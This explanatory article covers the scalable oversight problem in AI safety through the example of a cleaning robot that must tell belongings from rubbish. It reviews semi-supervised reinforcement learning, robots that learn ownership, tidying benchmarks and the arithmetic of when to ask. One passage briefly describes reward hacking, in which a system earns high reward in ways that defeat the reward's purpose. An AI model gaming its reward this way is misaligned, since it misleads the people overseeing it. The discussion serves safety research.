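# Learning from Rare Human Checks: How a Robot Can Learn What to Keep and What to Discard

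## The problem: a cleaning robot and a check that is too costly to repeat

Scalable oversight is a problem in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. In its original form, it concerns goals that people can judge well but that it is impractical to judge often, so a machine has to learn to respect them from a few human verdicts. The name and the best-known example come from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper lists five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour by badly designed machine-learning systems, and illustrates all five with a fictional robot that cleans up messes in an office.

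In the scalable oversight example, the robot should throw out things that probably belong to nobody, such as a stray candy wrapper, and put aside things that might belong to somebody, such as a stray cellphone. The people in the office can check on the robot by saying whether they have lost anything, but they may be able to do this only rarely. The question is whether the robot can still find a way to do the right thing.

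Amodei and colleagues chose a modest example deliberately. They thought that discussion of superintelligent machines with the wrong goals tended to become speculative and imprecise, and that practical problems with existing methods were a better place to start. They expected such problems to grow as machines acted with less supervision. A speech recogniser that prints the wrong word does limited damage, because a person reads the word before anything happens. But if a cleaning robot throws out a phone, the bin bag may be gone before anyone notices the phone is missing.

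### Reward, episode, policy, proxy

The setting is mostly reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a number called the reward in return, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. An episode is one run of the task from start to end, here one evening's cleaning. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing an action based on what its sensors register. For a given object in a given place, the policy determines whether the robot bins it, leaves it, or sets it aside where its owner can reclaim it. Training shifts the policy towards whatever actions bring higher rewards.

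So the source of the reward matters a great deal. For office cleaning, Amodei and colleagues suggest roughly this objective: how happy would the user be with the work after spending a few hours looking at it in detail? This true objective includes whether anybody has lost a belonging. A check is an occasion on which a person supplies information about the true objective, for instance by answering whether anything is missing. Nobody has a few hours to spare for every training example, so the designers need quicker signals. Amodei and colleagues suggest using whether the user seems happy on seeing the office and whether there is visible dirt on the floor. These signals are proxies, which predict the result of a careful check but can be wrong.

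Visible dirt and the user's first impression are poor proxies for how well the robot handles stray belongings. Suppose the robot finds a phone under a desk and bins it. The floor is clear, the office looks tidy, and the user seems pleased in the morning. If the robot had put the phone on a shelf instead, the floor would be just as clear and the shelf slightly more cluttered. Visible dirt is the same in both cases, and the user's first impression is, if anything, better when the phone is binned. A robot that learned from these two proxies alone would have no reason to keep anything.

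### What sets this problem apart

Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where in the process things went wrong. In one class, the designer specified the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path, and more data will not fix that. In another class, the objective is right but the robot causes harm while learning, as when a robot experimenting with ways to mop puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet. The binned phone belongs to a third class, in which the designers know the right objective, or can at least evaluate it by consulting a person, but it is impractical to do so often, and the robot extrapolates badly from the few answers it gets.

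If people could say instantly and effortlessly after every evening whether the robot had thrown away anything of theirs, ordinary reinforcement learning would have the reward it needs and most of the difficulty would disappear. The robot might still throw away a few phones while it was learning, which is the mop problem again. Easier measurement would not solve the vase problem, though, because the reward would leave out the vase even if the designer could track the box to the millimetre.

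These classes overlap. A designer who cannot evaluate the true objective often enough trains on a proxy, which is a somewhat wrong objective. Amodei and colleagues point out that the gap between the proxy and the real goal worsens both unintended side effects, like the vase, and reward hacking, in which a system obtains a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. A thorough inspection might catch both. It seems fair to treat the scarcity of checks as one cause of wrong objectives as well as a problem in its own right.

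### Semi-supervised reinforcement learning

The formal version of the problem is semi-supervised reinforcement learning. It resembles ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the system sees its reward on only a small fraction of the episodes, or of the individual steps within them, while its performance still depends on the reward from all of them. In symbols, let there be $N$ episodes and let $r_i$ be the reward that episode $i$ deserves. The quantity that matters is the average over every episode,

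$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i,$$

but the robot observes $r_i$ only when $i$ falls in a set $L$ of checked episodes, and $L$ is much smaller than $N$. On the other evenings the robot still has its record of what it found, what it did with each object and how the floor looked afterwards. It lacks only the verdict.

Suppose the robot works 250 evenings a year and the staff answer questions about ten of them. The robot then observes its reward in 4 percent of episodes, but throwing away a phone counts against it just as much on the other 240 evenings.

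The choice of which ten evenings get the check makes a large difference, and the problem has two main versions. In the random version, the reward is visible on randomly chosen episodes. In the active version, the robot requests the reward where the answer would be most useful for learning, and the aim is to keep both the number of requests and the total training time low. Intermediate arrangements are also possible. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a stray phone turns up on one evening in 25, which makes ten phones a year. Ten checks on random evenings will catch an average of 0.4 phone evenings a year, so the robot could easily work for two years without any verdict about a phone. A robot that can choose might use all ten checks on evenings when it found one. This comparison is idealised because it assumes the robot can already recognise the evenings worth asking about, but it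 suggests why Amodei and colleagues call the active setting the most interesting.

They also give a baseline for judging any solution, which is to discard the unchecked evenings and run an ordinary learning algorithm on the checked ones. This works in principle but is generally very slow. The challenge is to use the unchecked evenings too, for instance by training a model to predict the missing rewards, so that the robot learns nearly as quickly and robustly as if people had checked every evening.

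The idea slightly predates the paper. Amodei and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their discussion draws heavily on an informal 2016 essay on semi-supervised reinforcement learning by Paul Christiano, one of the paper's six co-authors. The essay is one of the speculative posts on the design of safe and efficient AI systems in *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*. Others soon took up the idea or worked on closely related ones. In *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Finn, Yu and colleagues (2016) applied the term to robots that have access to a reward in a few settings but must succeed in many. Whether the robot is checked there depends on the place rather than the evening, as if only one office's staff answered its questions. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) added an explicit penalty for each look at the reward.

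### Two meanings of "scalable oversight"

The phrase "scalable oversight" has since acquired another meaning, so readers of recent work will usually need to check which one the author intends. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) describe both in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They define the 2016 problem as how to use limited human oversight effectively when training an AI model. They take the later meaning from a 2022 paper by Bowman and colleagues, where the problem is how to supervise systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

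A check that takes too much time to repeat often is different from one that a person may be unable to do. Any office worker can tell whether her phone is missing, and a cleverer robot would not make this harder, but she has other things to do than check every day. Someone who has to approve a long mathematical proof from a system that is better at mathematics than she is might be unable to tell whether the proof is right, even with the whole week free.

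Some authors conflate the two meanings. Elsewhere in the same paper, Bodkin and colleagues cite the 2016 work among those that anticipated AI output beyond human comprehension, which is closer to the later meaning than to the wrappers-and-phones example. They worry mainly about a version of the older problem, however. They argue that the volume of work by AI systems threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before that work becomes too advanced for experts to understand. If they are right, the 2016 problem still applies to more capable systems, and it may well cause trouble before the later one does.

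The cleaning robot poses the 2016 problem, and "scalable oversight" will have that meaning from here on.

### Three questions about one object

The example also combines three questions that a designer should keep separate: whether anybody owns the object, who owns it, and whether the owner would mind losing it.

Under Amodei and colleagues' rule, the robot throws out things that are unlikely to belong to anyone and puts aside things that might belong to someone. The check is whether "the humans involved" say they have lost anything, so it measures loss rather than ownership. It also assumes that the owner is one of those humans.

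For wrappers and phones the answers all line up, which is what makes the example so clean. Nobody claims the wrapper and nobody would miss it, whereas the phone has an owner who will be hunting for it by morning. It is easy to think of objects for which they do not line up:

- A dried-out ballpoint pen has an owner, who would be happy to see it go.
- A paper napkin with a sketch of a circuit on it looks like rubbish, and its owner may be furious.
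- A visitor left a scarf behind. Every employee can truthfully answer that they have lost nothing.

The scarf shows why the owner's identity matters. The robot can usually set an item aside without knowing whose it is, since whoever comes for it can find it on the shelf. But the person who carries out the check needs to know the owner, because asking the wrong people produces a reassuring but useless answer.

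All this affects what the robot learns. If its feedback consists of people's answers, it learns to predict reported losses, and a reported loss needs all three conditions at once. Assuming for simplicity that owners notice and report everything they mind losing, the chance of a report after the robot bins an object is

$$P(\text{report}) = P(\text{owned}) \times P(\text{owner asked} \mid \text{owned}) \times P(\text{owner minds} \mid \text{owned, asked}).$$

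Suppose that 90 percent of stray phones have an owner, that a third of those owners are visitors who have already left, and that every owner minds. Owners will then report 60 percent of binned phones missing, although 90 percent had an owner who minded the loss. Now suppose that 90 percent of stray ballpoint pens have an owner, that all the owners are staff, and that one in ten minds. Owners will then report 9 percent of binned pens missing.

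Both figures fall well short of the rate of ownership, but only the figure for phones is a mistake. If people do not care about the pens, a robot that treats most pens as rubbish is giving them what they want, and the ownership rule was too strict. The phone figure misstates the true objective, because a visitor's loss is as real as an employee's. More frequent checks on the same employees would not correct it, even if those checks were free.

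### Household robots in late 2026

As of October 2026, robots can pick up loose objects in a stranger's living room some of the time. On 17 September, the Californian humanoid robot maker Figure published results for its Helix 2.5 system in 30 unfamiliar homes. The robots completed 56 percent of their trials at tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. These are the company's own figures and have not been independently peer reviewed. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* describes the tidying as collecting scattered objects, including toys, and putting them in a basket, so it seems not to involve choosing what to keep and what to throw away. Figure's rival 1X is taking pre-orders for a $20,000 home robot, NEO, and plans its first US deliveries for 2026. NEO will do only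 basic chores by itself at first. For work it has not yet learned, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee with a virtual-reality headset steers the robot remotely, and the robot's software learns from the session, as SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* explains. A person will therefore decide what happens to a stray phone during those sessions.

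## Guessing whether an object belongs to someone

When no employee is steering the robot, it has to decide about the stray phone itself, usually with nobody around to ask. It can go by what the object is, what condition it is in, where it lies and who has been using it. All four cues predict ownership fairly well, but they sometimes fail, and some failures are serious because a few of the things people would most hate to lose look very much like rubbish.

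### Kind, condition, place and use

In the wrapper-and-phone example, a robot can make a good guess mostly by recognising the kind of object, because people keep phones and throw wrappers away. The kind of object is a much weaker cue for paper, jars, cardboard boxes and carrier bags, which people both keep and throw away. For example, a takeaway menu is litter unless someone has written a phone number on the back.

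An object's condition is enough to decide some of these cases. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) gives the example of a soda can, which a robot should discard if it is empty and keep if it is unopened. Condition is a poor guide for the paper's other example, a cherished photograph. A photograph that somebody has carried around for twenty years will be creased and faded, so a robot that treats wear as a sign of rubbish will throw it away.

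In an unfamiliar office, people seem to rely mainly on an object's location to guess whether it belongs to someone. Tan and colleagues assume that things on a desk probably belong to whoever sits there, and that dirty disposable cutlery probably belongs to nobody. But location can mislead, because objects get moved. A borrowed stapler sits on the borrower's desk, and a phone that slid off a chair lies on the floor with the crumbs.

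The last cue is use, meaning who has handled the object and how recently. Borrowing makes this cue misleading too, because the borrower of a stapler handles it more than its owner does during the loan. Everyone handles a shared object such as a coffee pot, so use doesn't identify a single owner. (Some systems allow for shared ownership, including the one in *Whose Is This?* (2026), which questions people when it is unsure.) A keepsake may go untouched for months even though its owner still wants it. The last person to use a paper cup has usually finished with it, so recent handling can show that an object is connected to someone without showing that she wants it back.

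### A robot that learns what belongs to whom

Tan and colleagues built an early system that combines several of these cues with what people tell the robot. They ran it on Baxter, a two-armed research robot, and by their account nobody had previously applied the learning of social rules to ownership in particular. The system keeps three kinds of record:

1. For each object, a probability of ownership for each person the robot knows. These can add up to more than one, because two people may own the same thing.
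2. Permissions for single objects, such as "do not throw away object 2".
3. General rules that forbid an action under some condition. The one that matters most for a cleaning robot is `forbid trash if ownedBy any`, which means that the robot must not throw away anything that belongs to anybody.

Because ownership is uncertain, a rule applies to a degree. Suppose the robot knows only one person, Alexis, and is 75 percent sure that a wallet is hers. The rule applies with a strength of 0.75 and forbids throwing the wallet away. If the user has set the threshold for obedience below that strength, the robot keeps the wallet; otherwise it throws the wallet away. Tan and colleagues leave the threshold to the user, and a sensible choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

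The robot may do anything that no rule forbids, so a new robot with no rules yet would throw everything away if asked to clear an office. The word "any" in the rule covers only the people the robot keeps track of. The visitor is not one of them, so the rule will protect the visitor's scarf only if the robot mistakenly suspects that it belongs to an employee.

A robot can learn the rules themselves from corrections. Tan and colleagues imagine a robot that reaches for a mug and hears "Don't, that's Casey's!" The speaker has conveyed that the mug is Casey's and that this is why the robot should not pick it up. People often supply only part of this. Someone who says "Don't throw this wallet away" has given an instruction about one wallet, and the system has to work out the rule behind it.

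The system searches for rules that cover the forbidden cases and leave the allowed ones alone. Suppose people have let the robot bin two wrappers, and somebody then stops it from binning a phone. The search starts with the broadest rule, "never bin anything", which would wrongly protect the wrappers. It then tries adding conditions, such as a colour, an area of the room or an owner, and prefers the versions that forbid the fewest allowed actions. "Never bin what somebody owns" fits all three cases. If the phone is black and the wrappers are not, "never bin anything black" fits too, and the system needs more examples to choose between the two rules. If a person later permits something that a rule forbids, the system looks for a narrower version of the rule that covers the permitted object and as few forbidden ones as possible, and makes it an exception to the original rule.

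People can also state a rule directly. The system may narrow the rule to fit earlier examples, but it does not widen it. Someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" might well mean only "while I'm using it", but she rarely means other people's belongings too.

To estimate who owns an unclaimed object, the system trains a separate statistical classifier for each person. The classifier gives the object a high probability of belonging to that person if it resembles things they have already claimed. It uses the object's position, its colour, and how recently each person touched it. It does not use the object's type or condition, so it could not tell a phone from a wrapper lying beside it unless the two differed in colour or in how recently each person had touched them.

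### What a reprimand implies

A robot that already knows the rule against discarding owned objects can learn from a reprimand that gives no reason. If someone stops it from throwing a notebook away, the notebook probably belongs to somebody. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Write $O$ for "somebody owns it" and $F$ for "a person forbids throwing it away":

$$P(O \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid O)\,P(O)}{P(F \mid O)\,P(O) + P(F \mid \text{not } O)\,P(\text{not } O)}.$$

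Suppose the robot starts with a 30 percent chance that the notebook has an owner. Suppose also that people always protect owned objects, and that they protect 10 percent of unowned ones for some other reason (a dead battery, for instance, should not go in the ordinary bin). Then

$$P(O \mid F) = \frac{1 \times 0.3}{1 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.30}{0.37} \approx 0.81.$$

One remark from a passer-by therefore raises the probability from 0.3 to about 0.81. The result depends on the starting probability and on how often people protect unowned objects. If people protected half of all unowned objects, the same remark would raise the probability only to 0.46. If they protected 10 percent, as before, a wrapper that started at 0.03 would end at 0.24, and it would still be more likely that the person had some other reason for the remark.

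Tan and colleagues calculate the terms of the formula by applying the learned rules to the object, once with the current ownership probabilities and once assuming that a particular person owns it. If no learned rule mentions ownership, the two results are the same and the reprimand does not change the ownership probabilities.

A surprising reprimand may mean that the object has an owner or that the robot's rules are incomplete. Ideally the system would weigh both explanations together, but Tan and colleagues had no principled way to estimate beforehand how likely each rule was, so they used a cut-off. If more than 10 percent of the permissions that people have given conflict with the current rules, the system looks for new rules. Otherwise it keeps its rules and revises its belief about the object. They also kept these inferred probabilities out of the classifiers' training data, because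 training a system on its own guesses makes it overconfident.

### Twenty blocks and three people

The main tests were simulations with 20 coloured blocks and three people. Each person owned five blocks, and the other five belonged to nobody. The system had to learn three rules: not to throw away anything that belonged to someone, not to pick up anything that belonged to the second person, and not to collect anything red. Tan and colleagues varied the share of blocks for which the system received permissions and averaged the results over 100 trials.

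| Accuracy of the learned rules | All permissions | Middle share | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners known for certain | 99.5% | 94.5% | 78.7% |
| Owners known with 40 to 80 percent certainty | 88.9% | 84.2% | 76.1% |

The paper gives the middle share as 75 percent in its description of the test but 50 percent in its table of results. A later remark about what happened when "at least 50%" of the permissions were available suggests the table is right.

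A system that learned no rules and assumed everything was allowed would score 58.3 percent, so the accuracies in the last column are less impressive than they look. F1, which runs from 0 to 1, is more informative because it falls both when the rules miss prohibitions and when they invent them. With a quarter of the permissions, F1 was about 0.52 whether or not the owners were certain. Rules learned from so few examples also tended to differ considerably in meaning from the true ones. A robot might behave well for a while because of a rule about black objects, then make a mistake with a white phone because the rule doesn't cover it.

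In the test closest to the cleaning robot's job, the system was told to throw away everything except what the rules protected. It began with no rules and no knowledge of who owned what, and someone corrected it after each mistake. It made an average of 6.32 mistakes over the 20 blocks, compared with 15 for a system that assumed everything was allowed.

That is quick learning, but the number of mistakes is a poor measure of whether belongings are safe, because it includes both attempts to discard a protected block and failures to discard one that nobody wanted. A robot that refused to discard anything would have made only five mistakes, one for each unowned block. Refusal still isn't the better policy, because those blocks would stay on the table forever.

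The arrangement also depended on a person who corrected every error. When no correction came, the system assumed its prediction was right and stored it as a new example. This is reasonable if somebody is watching each move. In an office with ten checks a year, a missing correction would usually mean that nobody had looked, and the robot would store every phone it threw away as an example of something that can be discarded.

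The simulated conditions also favored the cues. Each person's blocks lay in a cluster, and owners touched their blocks about once every 10 seconds, while other people touched them about once every 1,000 seconds. Nobody borrowed anything, though Tan and colleagues list borrowing among the things a future version should be able to represent.

One scene filmed with the physical robot shows a different weakness. A first user had stopped Baxter from throwing away his object. A second user then told it to throw the object away, and the robot refused and apologised. But when the second user claimed to be the sole owner, the robot complied. A claim of ownership is strong evidence if people are honest, but this robot had no way to tell when they weren't.

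### Watching people use their things

Most people will not go around an office telling a robot which objects are theirs, so a later approach is for the robot to watch them. In *COOL*, published in October 2026, Huber, Hammele and Pirk present a system that infers ownership from long observation, without asking people questions. It runs on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics.

The system first has to recognise the same backpack on different occasions. It groups sightings that match in appearance and, for fixtures such as tables, in position. It does the same for people, using their faces and bodies. A vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text, then describes what a person is doing with an object. The robot records the person, object, action, place and time of each event.

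When somebody asks whose backpack it is, a language model searches these records and answers that it belongs to a particular person, that it is shared, or that its owner is unknown. The model is instructed to give more weight to drinking from a bottle or picking it up than to holding it or standing near it. Events count for more if they are recent, recur, and agree across different places. The system works out the answer each time instead of storing it as a fact, so the answer can change if the backpack changes owners.

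A robot can watch only one room at a time, so a second language-model agent decides whether it should stay or move on, favouring rooms where people often use things and rooms the robot has not visited lately. On 15 simulated office logs, the agent made about 30 moves per log, compared with 182 for strategies that kept sweeping the building, and it was better at reporting changes correctly. The score measured how well it noticed changes in a room and did not directly measure whether it knew who owned the objects.

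Huber and colleagues report three tests on ownership. In the first, they used a language model to generate a record of one working day in an office, corrected it by hand, and wrote 79 questions about it. The system answered 89 percent of all the questions correctly and 100 percent of those about ownership. Without the records of people using objects, it answered only 33 percent of the ownership questions correctly, which supports the idea that use is the important cue. But only five of the 79 questions concerned ownership, and the record contained no perception errors. We also can't tell from the perfect score whether those five questions were easy or hard.

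In the second, more informative test, the system watched three hours of a television sitcom and answered 30 questions about who owned what, relying on its own imperfect recognition of people and objects. It got 84 percent right. Huber and colleagues then deliberately damaged its memory. Accuracy fell to 81 percent when they removed 40 percent of the sightings, to 48 percent when they removed 80 percent, and to 50 percent when they consistently mixed up identities. A robot can apparently miss much of what happens and still work out who owns an object, provided it does not confuse the people.

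The third test put the physical robot in an office with four rooms, ten people and 20 objects. The robot received commands such as "Go to Simba's ball", where Simba was the name given to one of the people, and a run succeeded if the robot stopped within a metre of the right object. Four of the five tasks depended on ownership, and the robot succeeded in 37 of 40 runs of those tasks. One task required it to tell apart two similar backpacks, and in another, one of the backpacks had moved since the robot last saw it with its owner. These abilities are useful, but the evidence was unambiguous, since each backpack or bottle was linked to one person, and the researchers had loaded the necessary observations into the robot's memory beforehand.

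Huber and colleagues acknowledge that ownership remains uncertain when people borrow objects, move them or handle them only briefly, and suggest asking questions or using name labels in those cases. They also raise privacy concerns. A robot that learns ownership this way keeps a long record of who touched what, where and when, which is a lot of data to collect to avoid discarding someone's belongings. The researchers obtained consent from everyone their robot observed.

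### Whose it is, and whether it is anyone's

A cleaning robot could do very well on all three of those tests and still be unable to recognise rubbish, because "owned", "shared" and "unknown" don't include a category for things that belong to nobody. The robot would probably class a wrapper that blew in from the corridor as unknown, along with a visitor's phone that it never saw in use. It should bin the wrapper and keep the phone.

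The paper cup is a harder case because the system's instructions count drinking among the strongest kinds of evidence. If someone drank from the cup twice this morning, the system may well classify it as hers. That was true until she finished her coffee, but records of use don't clearly show when a person stops wanting something.

Some arithmetic shows how far apart the two questions are. If an object has at most one owner, the probability that it belongs to a particular person, say Dana, is

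$$P(\text{Dana owns it}) = P(\text{somebody owns it}) \times P(\text{it is Dana's} \mid \text{somebody owns it}).$$

A wrapper on Dana's desk has only a 0.02 probability of belonging to anyone. If it does have an owner, that owner is almost certainly Dana, say with probability 0.95, so the probability that it is hers is 0.019. A phone on the floor of a corridor that 20 people use equally has an owner with probability 0.95, and each of the 20 is equally likely to be the owner, which gives 0.0475 per person. In both cases, the most likely owner has a probability below 0.05. A robot that considered only the most likely owner's probability would throw both objects away, although the phone almost certainly belongs to somebody.

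Whether to discard an object depends on the first factor, while finding a named person's backpack depends mostly on the second. Work on finding people's possessions can therefore advance a lot without helping the cleaning robot much. It would help the robot return the phone or know whom to ask about it.

Tan and colleagues' system at least addresses the right question, which is whether an object belongs to anyone. Its `ownedBy any` combines the probabilities of ownership for all the people it knows, and the discard task included five blocks that belonged to nobody. But the unowned blocks differed from the others in where they lay and how rarely people touched them. No block looked like rubbish, so the task didn't include objects that look like rubbish but that somebody values.

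### Common sense from language models

Recognising rubbish depends heavily on general knowledge about objects. Language models already contain much of this knowledge, including the fact that people throw away banana skins. Researchers began using it in tidying robots around 2023.

*TidyBot* (2023) describes a robot that learns where a particular person wants things put. Its software gives a language model a few examples of past placements, such as dried figs and macadamia nuts in a plastic box, a protein bar and a chocolate bar on a shelf, and vinegar and peanut oil on the middle rack. The model turns these into general rules that the robot can apply to new objects. A few examples are enough because the model can already relate figs to nuts. *RoboTidy* (2025), a later benchmark for tidying robots, includes a method that infers the rules from what the containers already hold, without the user's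 examples. It counts an object as correctly placed if it ends up in an acceptable container. Neither approach deals much with ownership, and a user who has said where an object belongs has already decided to keep it.

General knowledge about kinds of object is of little use if the robot cannot see what state the object is in. *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning* (Kwon, Hu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this problem with a Lego sports car on a desk. The robot should leave the car alone if it is a detailed model that somebody built for display, but put it away if it is a toddler's toy. The robot cannot tell which it is from across the room with a bag in front of the car.

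Their system starts with a list of the objects on a surface. For each one, a language model generates a question whose answer would affect how to tidy it, such as whether an apple is partly eaten. The model then picks the best of five camera angles for answering the question, for example from above to see whether an opaque cup is empty. The robot takes a close-up from that angle, and a vision-language model uses it to answer the question. The system adds the answer to the information gathered so far. After several rounds, the language model chooses one of five ways to tidy each object.

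Kwon and colleagues tested this on photographs of 308 objects on 70 real surfaces, 45 of them office desks. After five rounds, the system chose the option that most human annotators preferred about 28 percentage points more often than a version with no questions or close-ups, a statistically significant difference. Its advantage over a version that asked questions but had only the original wide photograph was about 6 points, which was not statistically significant. In a smaller test with a robot arm and 11 objects, the gap between the system and this second version was 18 points. One of the two surfaces in that test held rubbish, and the robot had to decide what to recycle, what to send to landfill and what to keep on the desk.

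These results are from 2023, and the models (GPT-4 and an early vision-language model called InstructBLIP) are several generations old. Current models would presumably read the photographs better. Disagreement among people is harder to remove through engineering. The human annotators agreed only 67 percent of the time on the best way to tidy an object, partly because their tastes differed, for instance over whether a slightly dusty keyboard needs cleaning. When Kwon and colleagues gave the language model the missing preference on seven questions it had got wrong, accuracy improved by 86 percent, which would be six of the seven.

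The test also shows how common sense could lead a robot to throw away something its owner wants to keep. For one cup, the five options included washing it if it had dried residue inside, and throwing it away if it was chipped or cracked. Most people might agree about chipped cups in general, but the owner of this cup might have drunk from it every morning for ten years, and no camera angle would reveal that. Kwon and colleagues present their method as a starting point for when the robot has no information about individual people, and accept that the robot should sometimes ask.

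### Sorting belongings from waste in 2026

More recent systems combine these abilities in one program. A worked example in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) closely resembles the cleaning robot's evening round. The robot waits until nobody is at the desk. It identifies an empty orange-juice bottle as rubbish, leaves a laptop and a power bank where they are, sends a notification without waiting for a reply, and drops the bottle in the bin. This is a single demonstration with easy objects, so it shows that the sequence is possible but not how often it would go wrong.

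*RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) is a broader test. It uses 50 simulated home layouts based on a real home, and tests both learned control policies and "coding agents", which are language models that write and run programs to control the robot. In one scenario, the robot has to tidy a room where belongings and waste are scattered about. It must put belongings, such as a wallet, a cap and a notebook, in their proper places, and waste, such as a used cup and an empty can, in the right bins.

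A coding agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the best score on this scenario, 20.7 out of 100, after ten rounds of improving its own control programs. The same agent scored 17.4 without those rounds, and coding agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon scored 9.5 and 6.0. Mao and colleagues break down the results by scenario for two learned policies, both of which scored below 2 without an agent directing them.

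The tidying score does not show that these agents cannot tell a wallet from a used cup, because it combines recognition with driving across the room, grasping and placing. There is no separate score for sorting belongings from waste. Across the four household scenarios, movement problems made up 82 percent of the execution faults that Mao and colleagues identified in the coding agents' runs. The robot also has a written "household memory" that specifies where belongings go and how to sort waste, so it seldom has to guess whether something is a belonging.

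Another part of the benchmark requires much less movement, because the robot only has to touch the right object. On it, the three coding agents scored 80.0 with Gemini 4 Argon, 60.0 with Claude Opus 5.5 and 38.3 with GPT-6 Astra, the reverse of their order at tidying. These scores average four kinds of choice, two of which are relevant here. In one, the robot uses rules it has been given to pick the recyclable or non-recyclable item from several pieces of waste. In the other, it picks the object a person needs from eight personal belongings on a sofa. Neither requires the robot to decide whether an object is waste or someone's belonging.

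The scoring is also a poor fit for the cleaning robot's problem. Mao and colleagues award points for progress on each part of the job and divide by the maximum. A robot that drops the wallet in the bin misses the points for storing it, as does a robot that never picks it up, and there seems to be no further deduction for using the bin. The owner would probably want one, because she can still pick up a wallet left on the sofa the next morning but might lose one thrown in the bin.

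## Throw away, set aside or ask: choosing under uncertainty

A robot can account for the difference between a wallet left on the sofa and one in the bin by comparing the expected loss from each of its choices. When it finds an object that may belong to somebody, it can throw the object away, set it aside, or ask. Let $p$ be the probability that somebody owns the object, $L$ the loss from throwing away an object that somebody owns, $h$ the loss from keeping the object on a shelf, and $q$ the loss from asking a question that establishes whether somebody owns it.

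Throwing the object away costs $L$ if it has an owner and nothing if it does not, so the expected cost is $pL$. Setting it aside costs $h$ in either case, provided the owner can get it back, and asking costs $q$ in either case. The robot should take the cheapest option, which means throwing the object away only if

$$pL < h \quad \text{and} \quad pL < q.$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that shelf space for a small object costs 10 cents and a question costs 1 dollar. Setting the object aside is then cheaper than asking, so the robot should throw it away only if $p$ is below $h/L$.

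| Object | Loss $L$ | Throw away only if $p$ is below |
|---|---|---|
| Candy wrapper | 0.05 | no limit |
| Child's drawing | 20 | 0.005 |
| Phone | 500 | 0.0002 |

The robot throws away the wrapper even if it certainly belongs to somebody, because storing it would be more trouble than losing it. It throws away the drawing only if the chance that it belongs to somebody is below 1 in 200, and the phone only if that chance is below 1 in 5,000.

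So the robot's decision should depend on how much an owner would lose as well as on the probability that there is an owner. If that probability is 2 percent for all three objects, the expected loss from binning them is a tenth of a cent for the wrapper, 40 cents for the drawing and 10 dollars for the phone. The robot should bin the wrapper and keep the other two.

### When a question is worth its price

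With these figures the robot should never ask about a single small object, because storing it costs a tenth as much as asking. For bulky objects, asking can be better. Suppose that storing a broken office chair costs 5, that throwing it away costs 80 if it has an owner, and that the probability of an owner is 0.3. Throwing it away then has an expected cost of 24, while keeping it costs 5 and asking costs 1.

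Asking can also be worthwhile when one answer covers many objects. Suppose the robot finds a box of 30 children's drawings, each with a 2 percent chance of having an owner. Throwing them all away has an expected penalty of 12. Keeping them all has a penalty of 3, and asking about each one separately has a penalty of 30. Asking one question about the whole box has a penalty of 1, so it is the best choice for this box and for any box with more than ten such drawings.

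This works only because the same answer tends to apply to everything in a box. If the reply is "some of them" and the robot then keeps everything, it has spent 4 when it could have spent 3 by not asking. Asking is still worthwhile if that happens less than two times in three. The person also has to look through the box, so the robot will probably spend more on a question about 30 drawings than on a question about one. It can spend up to 3 on the question before the shelf becomes the better choice.

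People also give wrong answers, which matters most for valuable things, so a quick "not mine" is a poor reason to throw away a phone. Suppose a phone has an owner with probability 0.95, and people wrongly disown such a phone 5 percent of the time. If the robot asks and then acts on the answer, the expected loss is at least $1 + 0.95 \times 0.05 \times 500 = 24.75$, compared with 0.10 for putting the phone on the shelf.

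*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) includes the chance that a person answers wrongly in a similar calculation. After failing at a task, a simulated robot arm can either try a repair based on its own diagnosis or ask a person first. A correct repair carries a penalty of 1, a wrong one 11 in total, and a question 3. The person's answer is right 80 percent of the time, useless 15 percent and wrong 5 percent. If the robot's diagnoses are right 40 percent of the time, it should ask, because the expected penalty is 5.4 for asking and 7.0 for acting. If they are right 80 percent of the time, it should act, because the expected penalty is 4.8 for asking and 3.0 for acting. Acting becomes the better choice at about 59 percent. That threshold rises to 82 percent if the penalty for a question is 1, and falls to 24 percent if it is 6.

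Pathak and Krishna then gave six open vision-language models the same choice and raised the penalty for asking a question from 1 to 10. Three models asked every time at every penalty, and none of the six adjusted how often it asked as the calculation requires. Larger models may well do better than these small ones, but the result is a reason to do the calculation outside the model.

Some robots decide when to ask based on their uncertainty alone. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), the robot asks when the entropy of its beliefs about a person's goal, a standard measure of uncertainty, exceeds a penalty for interrupting. The penalty jumps after each question and then falls steadily, which keeps the robot from asking too often. This penalty would suit a cleaning robot too, but entropy would suit it less well because it doesn't measure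 how much a mistake would lose. A wrapper with a 50 percent chance of having an owner has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no question, while a phone with a 1 percent chance has about 0.08 bits. A robot that followed entropy would ask about the wrapper first, although the expected loss from binning the wrapper is 2.5 cents and the expected loss from binning the phone is 5 dollars.

### The reject option

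Classification, the task of sorting cases into categories, has long used the idea of accepting a small, certain loss to avoid a risky decision. In 1970 Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to answer, which researchers call the reject option. In the simplest version, a wrong answer carries a loss of 1 and declining carries a loss of $c$. For two categories, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains, the classifier should answer only if one category has a probability above $1 - c$. If $c$ is 0.2, it should answer at any probability above 80 percent, whether that is 88 or 96 percent.

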